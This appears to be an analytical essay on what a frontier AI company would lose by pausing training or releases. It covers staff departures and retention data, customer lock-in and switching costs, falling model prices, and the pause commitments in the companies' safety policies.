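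Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI business, also left Google after it declined to release LaMDA. He raised $1.5 billion for a new company, Inflection AI, and built a cluster of 22,000 advanced Nvidia chips. He told ITPro that its chatbot still came out too late to catch OpenAI. Character and Inflection both had money and experienced founders, but neither overtook the leading companies. A leader that pauses for a few months therefore has less to fear from start-ups than from a rival that already has the chips, data and staff to use what a recruit knows.

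### Pay and movement since 2025

Meta tried that kind of hiring in 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers personally to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Altman said in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior hires could expect such sums. A bonus of that size would be 25 times the $4 million in unvested shares in the earlier example.

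The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reports that Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4, became chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory, and that about seven other OpenAI researchers also moved to Meta. Meta still trailed the frontier companies at the end of 2026. Money and recruits from the leader don't guarantee that a company will catch up quickly, although one that started closer to the frontier might have gained more from them.

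The venture capital firm SignalFire has published the most widely quoted retention figures. Its career data comes from software that tracks more than 650 million people and 80 million organizations (SignalFire, 2025). It counted how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The yearly losses in the table are calculated as if people left at a steady rate.

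| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied loss per year | Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 in 2025 |

For comparison, SignalFire (2026) found that about 9% of engineers leave large technology companies each year. The report gives no new retention figures for individual AI companies, so the first two columns describe people hired before most of the recent competition for talent. SignalFire also can't separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of Meta on LinkedIn, so Meta's 64% probably covers the whole company.

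The last column comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It compiled the data in August 2026 and left out managers, interns and non-technical staff. Nolan reported that Google DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two by the third quarter of 2026.

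This ratio depends heavily on how fast a company is hiring. Zeki found that research and engineering staff have grown by an average of about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. Combining these rates with the 2025 ratios gives about 7 departures a year for every 100 people at Anthropic at the start of the year, and about 21 at OpenAI. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are multi-year averages, but they suggest that people do leave Anthropic less often and that its ratio of 22 isn't only a result of rapid hiring. If a pause stopped hiring, the ratio would fall to zero even if no more people left than usual.

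SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were adding engineers only two to three times as fast as they were losing them. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is at least seven times as high. The two firms count different jobs over different periods, and both rely on what people disclose about their careers, so small differences between companies mean little.

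In 2025 SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% went to a direct competitor.

Zeki also reported that DeepMind had a net loss in language models, because specialists in these or in models that handle images and sound made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. These percentages describe the mix of skills, not the number of people. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. The departures could still be serious if those who left were more experienced than those who joined.

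Several current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people left for reasons including money offered by rivals, low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Because some researchers want to work for whoever is ahead, a company that lost its lead by pausing could keep losing them even after it resumed training.

### Leaving because the company won't slow down

In many of the best-known departures, researchers left because they thought their company was too careless. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned and said that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get enough compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year and later led the work on *AI 2027*, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly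 pushing aside people who focused on the safety of advanced AI.

Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he complained of growing limits on what he could publish and hoped to be more persuasive about AI's dangers from outside the industry. Leike and Brundage were unhappy about losing compute and publications, which capability researchers would also lose in a training halt.

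More safety leaders left OpenAI in 2026. According to Gizmodo, the company's Mission Alignment team ended in February and its former leader, Joshua Achiam, resigned in July. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left days later as OpenAI merged its safety and research groups. Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of AI safety teams, left the same month, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August. Some of them may have resigned because of the reorganization or for personal reasons rather than over safety.

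Jacob Coxon's motive is much clearer. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Giving up those shares makes his stated reason more believable, though he kept his shares in OpenAI.

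Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually force the company to skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify going faster.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, as Axios reported, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he believed the company was trying its best, and he didn't announce he was leaving. Counting resignations therefore understates how many employees want more caution.

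When OpenAI announced a partial pause in the summer of 2026, Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of its researchers would have left without it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported his argument but gave no figures to support it. Nobody can observe how many people would have resigned without the pause. Comparing resignations before and after it would help, but no company has published such a comparison.

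Some indirect evidence supports Freedman's view. By one count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, about a third of all the signatures. Many of them would presumably welcome a pause, although it's much easier to sign a petition for the whole industry to slow down than to resign because one company hasn't slowed down.

The count comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI fired them in October 2026. All three had worked on safety and alignment, and Wang had coined the word "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown. They wrote that OpenAI had acted so abruptly that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns. If they are right, OpenAI may have lost some of the goodwill it earned among safety staff by pausing.

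### Whom a pause would keep and lose

The effect of a pause on departures depends as much on the kind of pause as on the kind of employee. The table gives the most likely effects, judging from these cases and from what each group would lose.

| Staff | Training halt | Release delay |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who make models more capable | Lose their main work, and some leave if it lasts | Can continue, though outsiders don't see the results |
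| People who turn models into products | Little change at first | Lose the launch they worked for, and some leave, as Shazeer did |
| Safety researchers | Gain time and perhaps chips, so more of them stay | Gain time for tests, so more of them stay |
| Engineers who run existing models | Little change | Little change |

Losing a capability researcher can hurt a company's lead more than losing a safety researcher. A capability researcher who joins a rival can speed it up, while a safety researcher who leaves in protest may go to a nonprofit, as Brundage planned to do, and add nothing to a rival's speed. A company that cares only about its lead therefore has more reason to please its capability researchers. But a company that pauses to work on safety needs safety researchers, so losing them makes the pause less useful even if the lead stays the same.

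A lab that paused briefly would probably lose few people. SignalFire's figures imply that Anthropic loses about 3% of its staff in an ordinary three months. Even if a pause tripled that rate, it would lose about 8%. Researchers who expect to be training models again in three months have little reason to give up their unvested shares, and those who do leave need time to become useful elsewhere. An open-ended pause would be riskier, because researchers couldn't tell how long their work would be on hold.

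An average can hide the loss of a few people who matter far more than the rest, and such people can move quickly. In July 2026 Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, an AI start-up she had co-founded, saying she was exhausted. 凤凰网 reported that within 48 hours she had joined OpenAI to lead its work on AI that improves itself. Employees can also leave together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. A chief executive would have a better chance of preventing this by explaining the reasons for a pause and giving a date for ending it.

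### When AI does more of the research

Departures might matter less as AI takes over more research, because an employee who leaves can't take the AI systems or the chips that run them. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", and Anthropic's business plan depends on AI systems that build better ones.

The effect of researchers leaving depends on whether AI replaces researchers or works under their direction. Suppose AI does 80% of a company's research and 5% of the human researchers leave. If people and AI do interchangeable work, output falls by 1%, because the departures affect only the 20% that people do. If people choose the experiments and AI carries them out, output could fall by the full 5%, because each person who leaves was also directing a share of the AI's work.

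Late in 2026 the evidence favoured the second possibility. SignalFire reported that one capable engineer can do work that used to need five or six specialists, and that large technology companies pay their best engineers as much as directors or more. Frontier companies were still hiring researchers quickly, and OpenAI chose a well-known scientist to lead its research on self-improving AI. These companies would have less reason to compete for researchers if their AI systems could already replace them.

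Automating research also doesn't stop departing researchers from taking what they know to a rival. A rival with its own automated researchers could test a recruit's ideas in days instead of months, so the same knowledge might shorten the lead by more than it would have in the past. If the leader limited its use of its newest model for safety reasons, its research would again depend more on people, just when some of them had a reason to leave.

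## Customers: how fast they leave and what holds them

A rival that catches up during a pause will go after the leader's customers as well as its researchers. If switching costs are high, the leader can stop improving its models for a while and keep most of its sales, but any customers who do sign with a rival will be hard to win back. Every company therefore has a reason to release its models early and sign customers first.

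### How lock-in changes competition

A customer with high switching costs is in effect choosing a supplier for years, but its contract may fix the price only for the first purchase. Suppliers therefore offer a low price to win the customer and charge more once it can't easily leave. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of economic research, calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

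Suppose any supplier would spend $100,000 a year to serve a customer, and switching would cost the customer $30,000. In the second year, the current supplier can charge up to $130,000, because switching to a rival that charges $100,000 would cost the customer just as much. Suppliers expect this, so they compete for the customer in the first year by cutting the price to $70,000. The customer pays $200,000 over the two years, just as it would without switching costs. In practice, though, Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise average prices than lower them, partly because companies compete less hard for each other's established customers.

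In this example, a supplier would give up as much as $30,000 in the first year to win the customer. It can compete by cutting its price or releasing a better model before its rivals do. A company that delays a release therefore loses more than the sales it misses during the delay, because customers who choose a rival in that time may stay there. A leader that halts only training can keep signing up customers until a rival passes it.

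The amount of business not yet committed to a supplier depends on how fast the market is growing. Businesses' spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in the year to September 2026, according to *2026* (2026), a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. At that pace, spending would grow by about half during a three-month pause, so about a third of spending at the end of the pause would have been added since it began.

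Growth was much slower in the autumn. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) analysed payments by US businesses that use Ramp, a provider of company cards and expense software. Their AI spending rose only 1.65% in October. At that rate, less than 5% of spending would be new after three months. A leader that pauses in a slow market has less new business to lose, but also less growth to make up for any customers who leave.

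A large customer base can also make a leader compete less aggressively on price. If it charges everyone the same price, a discount for newcomers reduces what it earns from existing customers. Farrell and Klemperer explain that such a leader tends to earn what it can from its base while smaller rivals gradually gain share. This effect is probably weaker in AI, where companies negotiate discounts with individual large customers.

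Their survey also covers network effects, which make a product more useful as more people adopt it. Markets with strong network effects can end up with a single supplier, and a company that loses its lead may never regain it. Language models have weaker network effects than a social network or a phone system, because one business gains little when another uses the same model. A leader that paused would therefore be more likely to lose customers gradually than all at once.

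### What customers have promised to buy

Much of Anthropic's revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and customers can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. Kahn reports that the company had $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, of which about $13.1 billion (80%) came from businesses that pay by usage.

At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in signed contracts for services it hadn't yet delivered. That is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter pace, and about 1% of the roughly $900 billion it owes for compute and leases.

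Customers who pay per use don't need to cancel anything to leave. They can move simple tasks to a cheaper model one month and programming work to a rival the next, and Anthropic's revenue falls each time. Anthropic might not recognize the loss until much of the work is gone.

Anthropic has been trying to move its business customers to multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, in which they promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a lower price per token. With enough of these contracts, it could pause for three months and still collect the minimums, even from customers who had begun using a rival's model. But a pause would make new contracts harder to sell, since anyone who signs for several years is also paying for models that don't exist yet.

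*Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, an analysis by the technology research firm Forrester, predicted firmer pricing after the stock market listing because AI companies were still subsidizing part of their customers' use. That would be the second stage of bargain-then-ripoff pricing, in which a company charges more once customers are locked in. But prices fell in the months before the listing. Price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic would have had little reason to charge customers less if they were firmly locked in.

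### What makes leaving harder or easier

Switching costs are highest where a model is part of a larger system. In *Anthropic*, an analysis for the financial data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) points out that businesses have connected Claude Code to their compliance rules and to the software they use to test and release their code. A better model from a rival doesn't replace those connections. Rolfes estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, while switching costs last, but gives no measurement of those costs.

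Employees also get used to a tool and learn which instructions work with it. Large companies may need a security and legal review before they let a new supplier handle confidential data. But data rules can also push customers away. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention in Claude Fable among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the summer.

Stored information could tie customers more closely to a supplier. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a place in ChatGPT for businesses to keep information about themselves, according to *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). A customer with years of documents and instructions there would have to move them or start again when changing suppliers.

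Other developments make leaving easier. Many AI companies accept requests in similar formats, so a developer can sometimes change models by editing a few lines of code. Routing software sends each request to whichever model suits it best. OpenRouter, for example, offers developers hundreds of models through one service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell models from several AI companies through their cloud services, so a customer can often try a new one under a contract it already has.

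The cost of switching matters most in comparison with what a customer spends. A customer gains by leaving if:

monthly benefit × months the benefit lasts > switching cost

SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports Ramp's September figures, in which the typical firm in the top 1% spent $9,568 per employee per month on AI and the median firm spent $15.70.

Suppose a rival offers the same service for 20% less, and the heavy user needs five engineers for two months to switch. At $25,000 per engineer per month, the switch costs $250,000. The heavy user would save $191,000 a month and recover that cost in less than six weeks. The median firm would save $314 a month, which wouldn't pay for a day of one engineer's time.

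The customers with the most to gain from switching also bring in most of the money. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the research firm Sacra, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. They spent an average of $2.2 million each.

Customers are also more likely to leave if they expect a long pause. If the leader has promised to resume after three months, a customer who would need six to recover the cost of switching does better to wait. An open-ended pause gives the same customer a reason to go. Customers who leave may keep the software that connects them to the old supplier, which would make returning cheaper than leaving was.

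### How much customers actually switch

Many businesses already pay more than one AI company. In October 2026, 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI. So at least 28.6% (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) paid both, which is half of the businesses that paid for AI. Some may have only a few subscriptions with one of the two, but they could move work between suppliers without starting from nothing.

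| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses paying Anthropic | 41% (May 2026) | 44.8% (October 2026) | Begeek, Kharazian |
| Businesses paying OpenAI | 39% (May 2026) | 40.6% (October 2026) | Begeek, Kharazian |
| Businesses paying SpaceXAI, which makes Grok | 4.1% (September 2026) | 6.3% (October 2026) | Kharazian |
| Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to models | 40% (2025) | 55% (2026) | Menlo Ventures |
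| OpenAI's share of the same spending | 27% (2025) | 31% (2026) | Menlo Ventures |
| Google's share of the same spending | 21% (2025) | 9% (2026) | Menlo Ventures |
| AI companies' own share of spending on coding tools | 22% (2025) | 71% (2026) | Calculated from Menlo Ventures |

The May figures come from Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), which also reports that businesses change models easily depending on performance, price and data rules. Ramp's customers include unusually many start-ups and technology companies, so they probably switch more readily than a bank or a hospital would. Menlo Ventures has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, but its figures and Ramp's both show that Anthropic was ahead.

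Google may have lost share without losing customers. If spending on direct access to models grew as fast as all business spending on AI, Google's sales more than doubled while its share fell by over half. Most of the change in share would then come from new spending going to Anthropic and OpenAI. In a market growing that fast, a pausing leader could keep every customer and still lose much of its share.

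Spending on coding tools shifted faster. Spending on the AI companies' own coding tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on all others grew from about $3.4 billion to $10 billion. Programmers were evidently willing to adopt a new tool when it worked better. But the shift may have made customers harder to win away than they were in 2025, because independent tools often let users choose among several companies' models, while Claude Code comes from a company that wants to sell its own.

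Customers can still switch providers, even when doing so is harder. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarized a report by The Information that OpenAI had used deep discounts to take business from Anthropic. The payroll software company Rippling moved its coding work to OpenAI, which also offered discounts to the coding platform Replit, the training company DataCamp and a US bank. These few examples don't show how common this is, but they are the large, technically skilled buyers for whom switching pays off quickly.

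Total spending by existing customers can hide such losses. Rolfes estimated in June that Anthropic's existing customers were spending at least 40% more than a year earlier, even after subtracting those who had left. Spending would still rise 40% if a fifth of it disappeared and the rest grew by 75%. The estimate predates the S-1 and doesn't show how many customers stayed.

### Anthropic's slower third quarter

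Anthropic's summer 2026 results are the best available evidence of what happens when customers become less enthusiastic about a leading company's models. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing about 144% the quarter before. Most of the third quarter's growth had come by July. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, concluded that the company barely grew from July to September. 赵, in *Anthropic业绩"好但不够好"*, reported estimates of 3.4% to 6.6% monthly growth for August and September, down from about 33% earlier in the year.

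Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to the quality of Anthropic's models. He writes that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Ramp's data fits this account. The share of businesses paying OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points in September, compared with 0.25 points for Anthropic.

Other causes can explain much of the slowdown, though. According to SaaStr, Anthropic added $5.40 billion in revenue in the third quarter, $1.44 billion less than the $6.84 billion it added in the second. Price cuts and discounts account for $0.6 billion of that difference. Customers may also have used less AI during their summer holidays. SaaStr found that the Christmas holidays had reduced use by about 20% for two weeks, equivalent to 3% of a quarter's revenue. A similar dip in summer would have cost Anthropic about $0.5 billion.

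| Explanation | Possible effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price cuts and discounts | $0.6 billion | Anthropic's own figure |
| Summer holidays | $0.5 billion | Assumes a dip as large as at Christmas |
| Weaker models and everything else | $0.3 billion | What remains |

The last row probably understates the effect of weaker models, because Anthropic might have offered smaller discounts if its models had been clearly better than OpenAI's. Some of the $0.6 billion may therefore belong in that row too. The choice of comparison matters even more. If Anthropic had kept growing at 144% a quarter, it would have earned about $28 billion, $11 billion more than it did. Nobody could expect that rate to last, but adding the same number of dollars each quarter is a modest standard for a company that had just more than doubled its revenue.

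SaaStr reports that monthly spending per employee among the heaviest users, Ramp's top 1%, also fell 13% from July to August, then recovered most of the loss in September. Kharazian attributes the slowdown mainly to falling prices. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. But Anthropic didn't publish the newer model's safety documentation until September, so its lower price can't explain the August drop. Ramp warns that its figures for the top 1% are volatile because the group is small.

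Anthropic's customers probably didn't simply move to OpenAI, because OpenAI's revenue was also well below expectations in September. A better OpenAI model could explain Anthropic's slower growth, but not OpenAI's shortfall. Lower prices and caution among heavy users would have affected both companies.

Weaker models were therefore probably one cause of Anthropic's slowdown, but not the only one and perhaps not the largest. The company still added more than $5 billion in quarterly revenue with models that many users disliked, which is mildly encouraging for a leader considering a short pause. But Anthropic kept releasing new models, so its customers could expect the next one to be better. They might have been less patient if the company had announced a pause.

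Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. It hadn't picked up in Ramp's data by October, when token spending rose 0.5% for Anthropic and 2.1% for OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.2, which put Anthropic back in first place on Artificial Analysis' index, came out only in November.

### What a model is worth after it stops improving

Even customers who stay will expect to pay a pausing company less, because the price of a given level of capability falls quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents.

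If a company has to match the market price for a fixed level of capability, its revenue from a fixed amount of work after t months is:

revenue = starting revenue × 13^(−t/12)

Suppose the company earns $1 billion a month at first and spends $150 million a month to serve its customers, roughly Anthropic's ratio in the first half of 2026.

| Time since the start | Monthly revenue for the same work | Increase in use needed to keep earning $1 billion |
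|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $527 million | 1.9 times |
| 6 months | $277 million | 3.6 times |
| 12 months | $77 million | 13 times |

After about nine months, revenue no longer covers the original $150 million cost of serving customers. A company that halted training could avoid this by making its existing model cheaper to run. If its costs fell as fast as its prices, it would still make money on every sale, but less as prices fell.

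Prices fall even faster when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the price falls 66% in the first quarter after a model reaches a given level of capability, which would leave the company in the example with $340 million a month. Two years later, the price is falling 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competition brings the price down.

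A leader that paused wouldn't face the whole price decline at once. It could hold the price of its best model while no rival sold the same capability. Some of the measured decline comes from companies undercutting their own older models, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5, and a paused leader would stop doing this. Its cheaper models would face more immediate pressure. About 70% of token spending on Ramp in October went to Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models. If a leader with the same split held its top-model prices and matched the market on the remaining 30%, its revenue for the same work would fall about 14% in three months.

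Open-weight models add to the pressure even when few customers use them. Menlo Ventures found that they account for 19% of use but only 4% of spending, which implies that they cost less than a fifth as much per unit of use as closed models. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share, because customers can point to them when negotiating. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat is smaller than it looks because frontier companies keep making their own models cheaper and better. This protects a company only as long as it keeps making those improvements.

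*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the price decline that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Benchmarks leave out much of what businesses pay for, such as reliability, support and the staff who check a model's work, and those costs probably fall more slowly.

The prices customers actually paid fell less than 13-fold a year for much of 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that the average price businesses on Ramp paid per token fell 41% from March to early September. At that rate, it would fall roughly threefold in a year. One likely reason is that customers keep moving to newer models, which cost more than old ones. They also drop old models quickly, as Cawley (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*. A company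 with nothing new to sell would miss these upgrades, and its average price would fall faster than its rivals'.

Greater use can make up for lower prices. Kharazian found that the average price per token fell another 21% in about a month in the autumn, while spending on OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokens rose slightly. Customers must therefore have bought nearly 30% more tokens. But both companies kept releasing better models, and use might not grow as fast at a company that had stopped.

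Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly concludes that a company can't rely for long on a fixed level of capability, because the best models that run on a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less. The company has to build better models or offer something else, such as better integrations with customers' software. During a training halt, it could assign its product engineers to such integrations, which would raise customers' switching costs while its researchers worked on safety.

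## Promises to pause, and what companies did from 2022 to 2026

A company that stops improving its models can lose customers and pricing power within months, so a promise to stop is easier to make than to keep. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made such promises in writing. Each has also held back a model at least once, and OpenAI has stopped some of its training.

### The first Claude

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it feared a public launch would set off a race to build more powerful systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic put Claude on sale on 14 March 2023, after private trials with companies such as Notion and Quora. It explained that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

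By waiting, Anthropic lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch. By the end of 2023, press estimates put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $1.6 billion and Anthropic's at around $100 million. Amodei has since said that the decision to wait probably gave away the lead in consumer AI. Some of the revenue gap would have existed anyway, because OpenAI had Microsoft's money and already sold its models to developers. Anthropic might also have failed to make a product that millions of people wanted, since ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI.

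The safety benefit was small. Anthropic postponed a public race by about half a year, if at all, and may even have helped to start one, since a company that withholds a product can still alarm rivals who know about it. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's managers hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and two co-authors praised the delay for a different reason in an October 2023 paper on AI policy. They called it a costly signal, an action that makes a company's promises more believable because it is expensive. Altman objected to the paper's criticism of OpenAI a few weeks before the board dismissed him.

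By 2026, Anthropic had recovered from its loss. Businesses were spending more on its models than on OpenAI's, and investors valued the company more highly. But few customers had chosen a supplier in 2022, so a late start did less harm than it would today, and Anthropic kept training better models while it waited. Its recovery shows that a company can survive a release delay, which is much easier than surviving a halt to its research.

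### What the companies put in writing

Anthropic made its best-known promise to pause in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and listed safeguards for each level. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had the required safeguards in place, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until it did. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI, and Anthropic would consult governments before invoking the exception.

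The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep existing models available to customers during one. By that standard, in late 2026 it was still prepared for a short pause, but less prepared for one that drove customers away permanently.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made a similar promise at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

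Both leading companies then changed their policies to account for competition. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk publicly and press the US government to act.

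OpenAI put a similar clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. The third condition is the hardest to meet honestly, because a second unsafe model usually adds some risk.

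The same framework has a stricter rule for its highest category, "Critical", which includes models that could break into many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had suitable safeguards.

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in version 3.0 of the RSP, on 24 February 2026. It divided the policy into steps it would take whatever others did and recommendations for the whole industry, and moved many of the strictest safeguards into the recommendations. It committed instead to publishing regular reports on its models' risks and to at least matching its competitors' safety efforts.

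Anthropic retained one promise to slow down, in an appendix about competitors. It would delay development if it believed both that the risk of catastrophe was significant and that it was clearly ahead of its rivals. It could continue once it no longer had a significant lead. Anthropic's policy thus includes the lead-then-slow plan, but the company decides for itself how large a lead has to be. If the leading companies are only weeks apart, it could easily conclude that the promise doesn't apply.

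| Policy | When the company must stop or wait | How competitors affect the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP, September 2023 | When safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Only in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic's RSP, October 2024 | The same | Safeguards may drop if a rival has none and Anthropic adds little risk |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Before releasing a "High" risk model, or while developing a "Critical" one, until safeguards are ready | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
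| Anthropic's RSP 3.0, February 2026 | When the risk of catastrophe is significant and Anthropic has a significant lead | Without a significant lead, it need not delay |

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, but governments had done little. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. One company might not be able to achieve some safeguards alone, such as protection against the best state hackers. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

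Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the same magazine that the change showed safety methods were not keeping up with the models. He liked the new emphasis on public reporting but worried that danger could now rise gradually, with no point at which the company had to stop.

The argument about less careful rivals is sound if Anthropic's safeguards are better and its customers would switch to a company with weaker ones. But any company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can make the same argument, and most probably do. Competition was also the main reason to make a promise in advance, because a company with no rivals would lose little by pausing and would have little need to commit to it.

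The old promise was never clearly tested, because Anthropic announced no pause under it in more than two years. The closest thing to a test was in May 2025, when Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4. About a week earlier, the company had narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The change may have been reasonable, but it shows how a company can meet its own requirement by loosening it.

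Anthropic's S-1 didn't restore the original promise. Mowshowitz found a commitment to an industry-wide slowdown in it, but that is weaker than the commitment in the February appendix, under which Anthropic would slow down alone when it is far enough ahead.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after it dropped the promise, Anthropic announced its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. Anthropic limited access to about 50 organizations so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. The organizations included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software.

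Most customers waited about two months. In June Anthropic released a safer version more widely, and Dianne Penn, a product manager there, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it.

Anthropic has not published revenue for Mythos Preview alone, and direct sales were probably small at first. It gave the participants up to $100 million in free credits, or about $2 million for each of 50 organizations, which is close to the average annual spending of its large customers. After using the credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, about three times the later price of Claude Fable 5.2.

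Sales of other models more than made up for the missing customers. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, though it withheld its best model for most of that second quarter. It might have earned even more with a full release, but it was already short of computing capacity, and a large, expensive model would have used the same chips as Claude Code. Withholding the model therefore cost Anthropic little revenue. A company with spare chips would have given up more.

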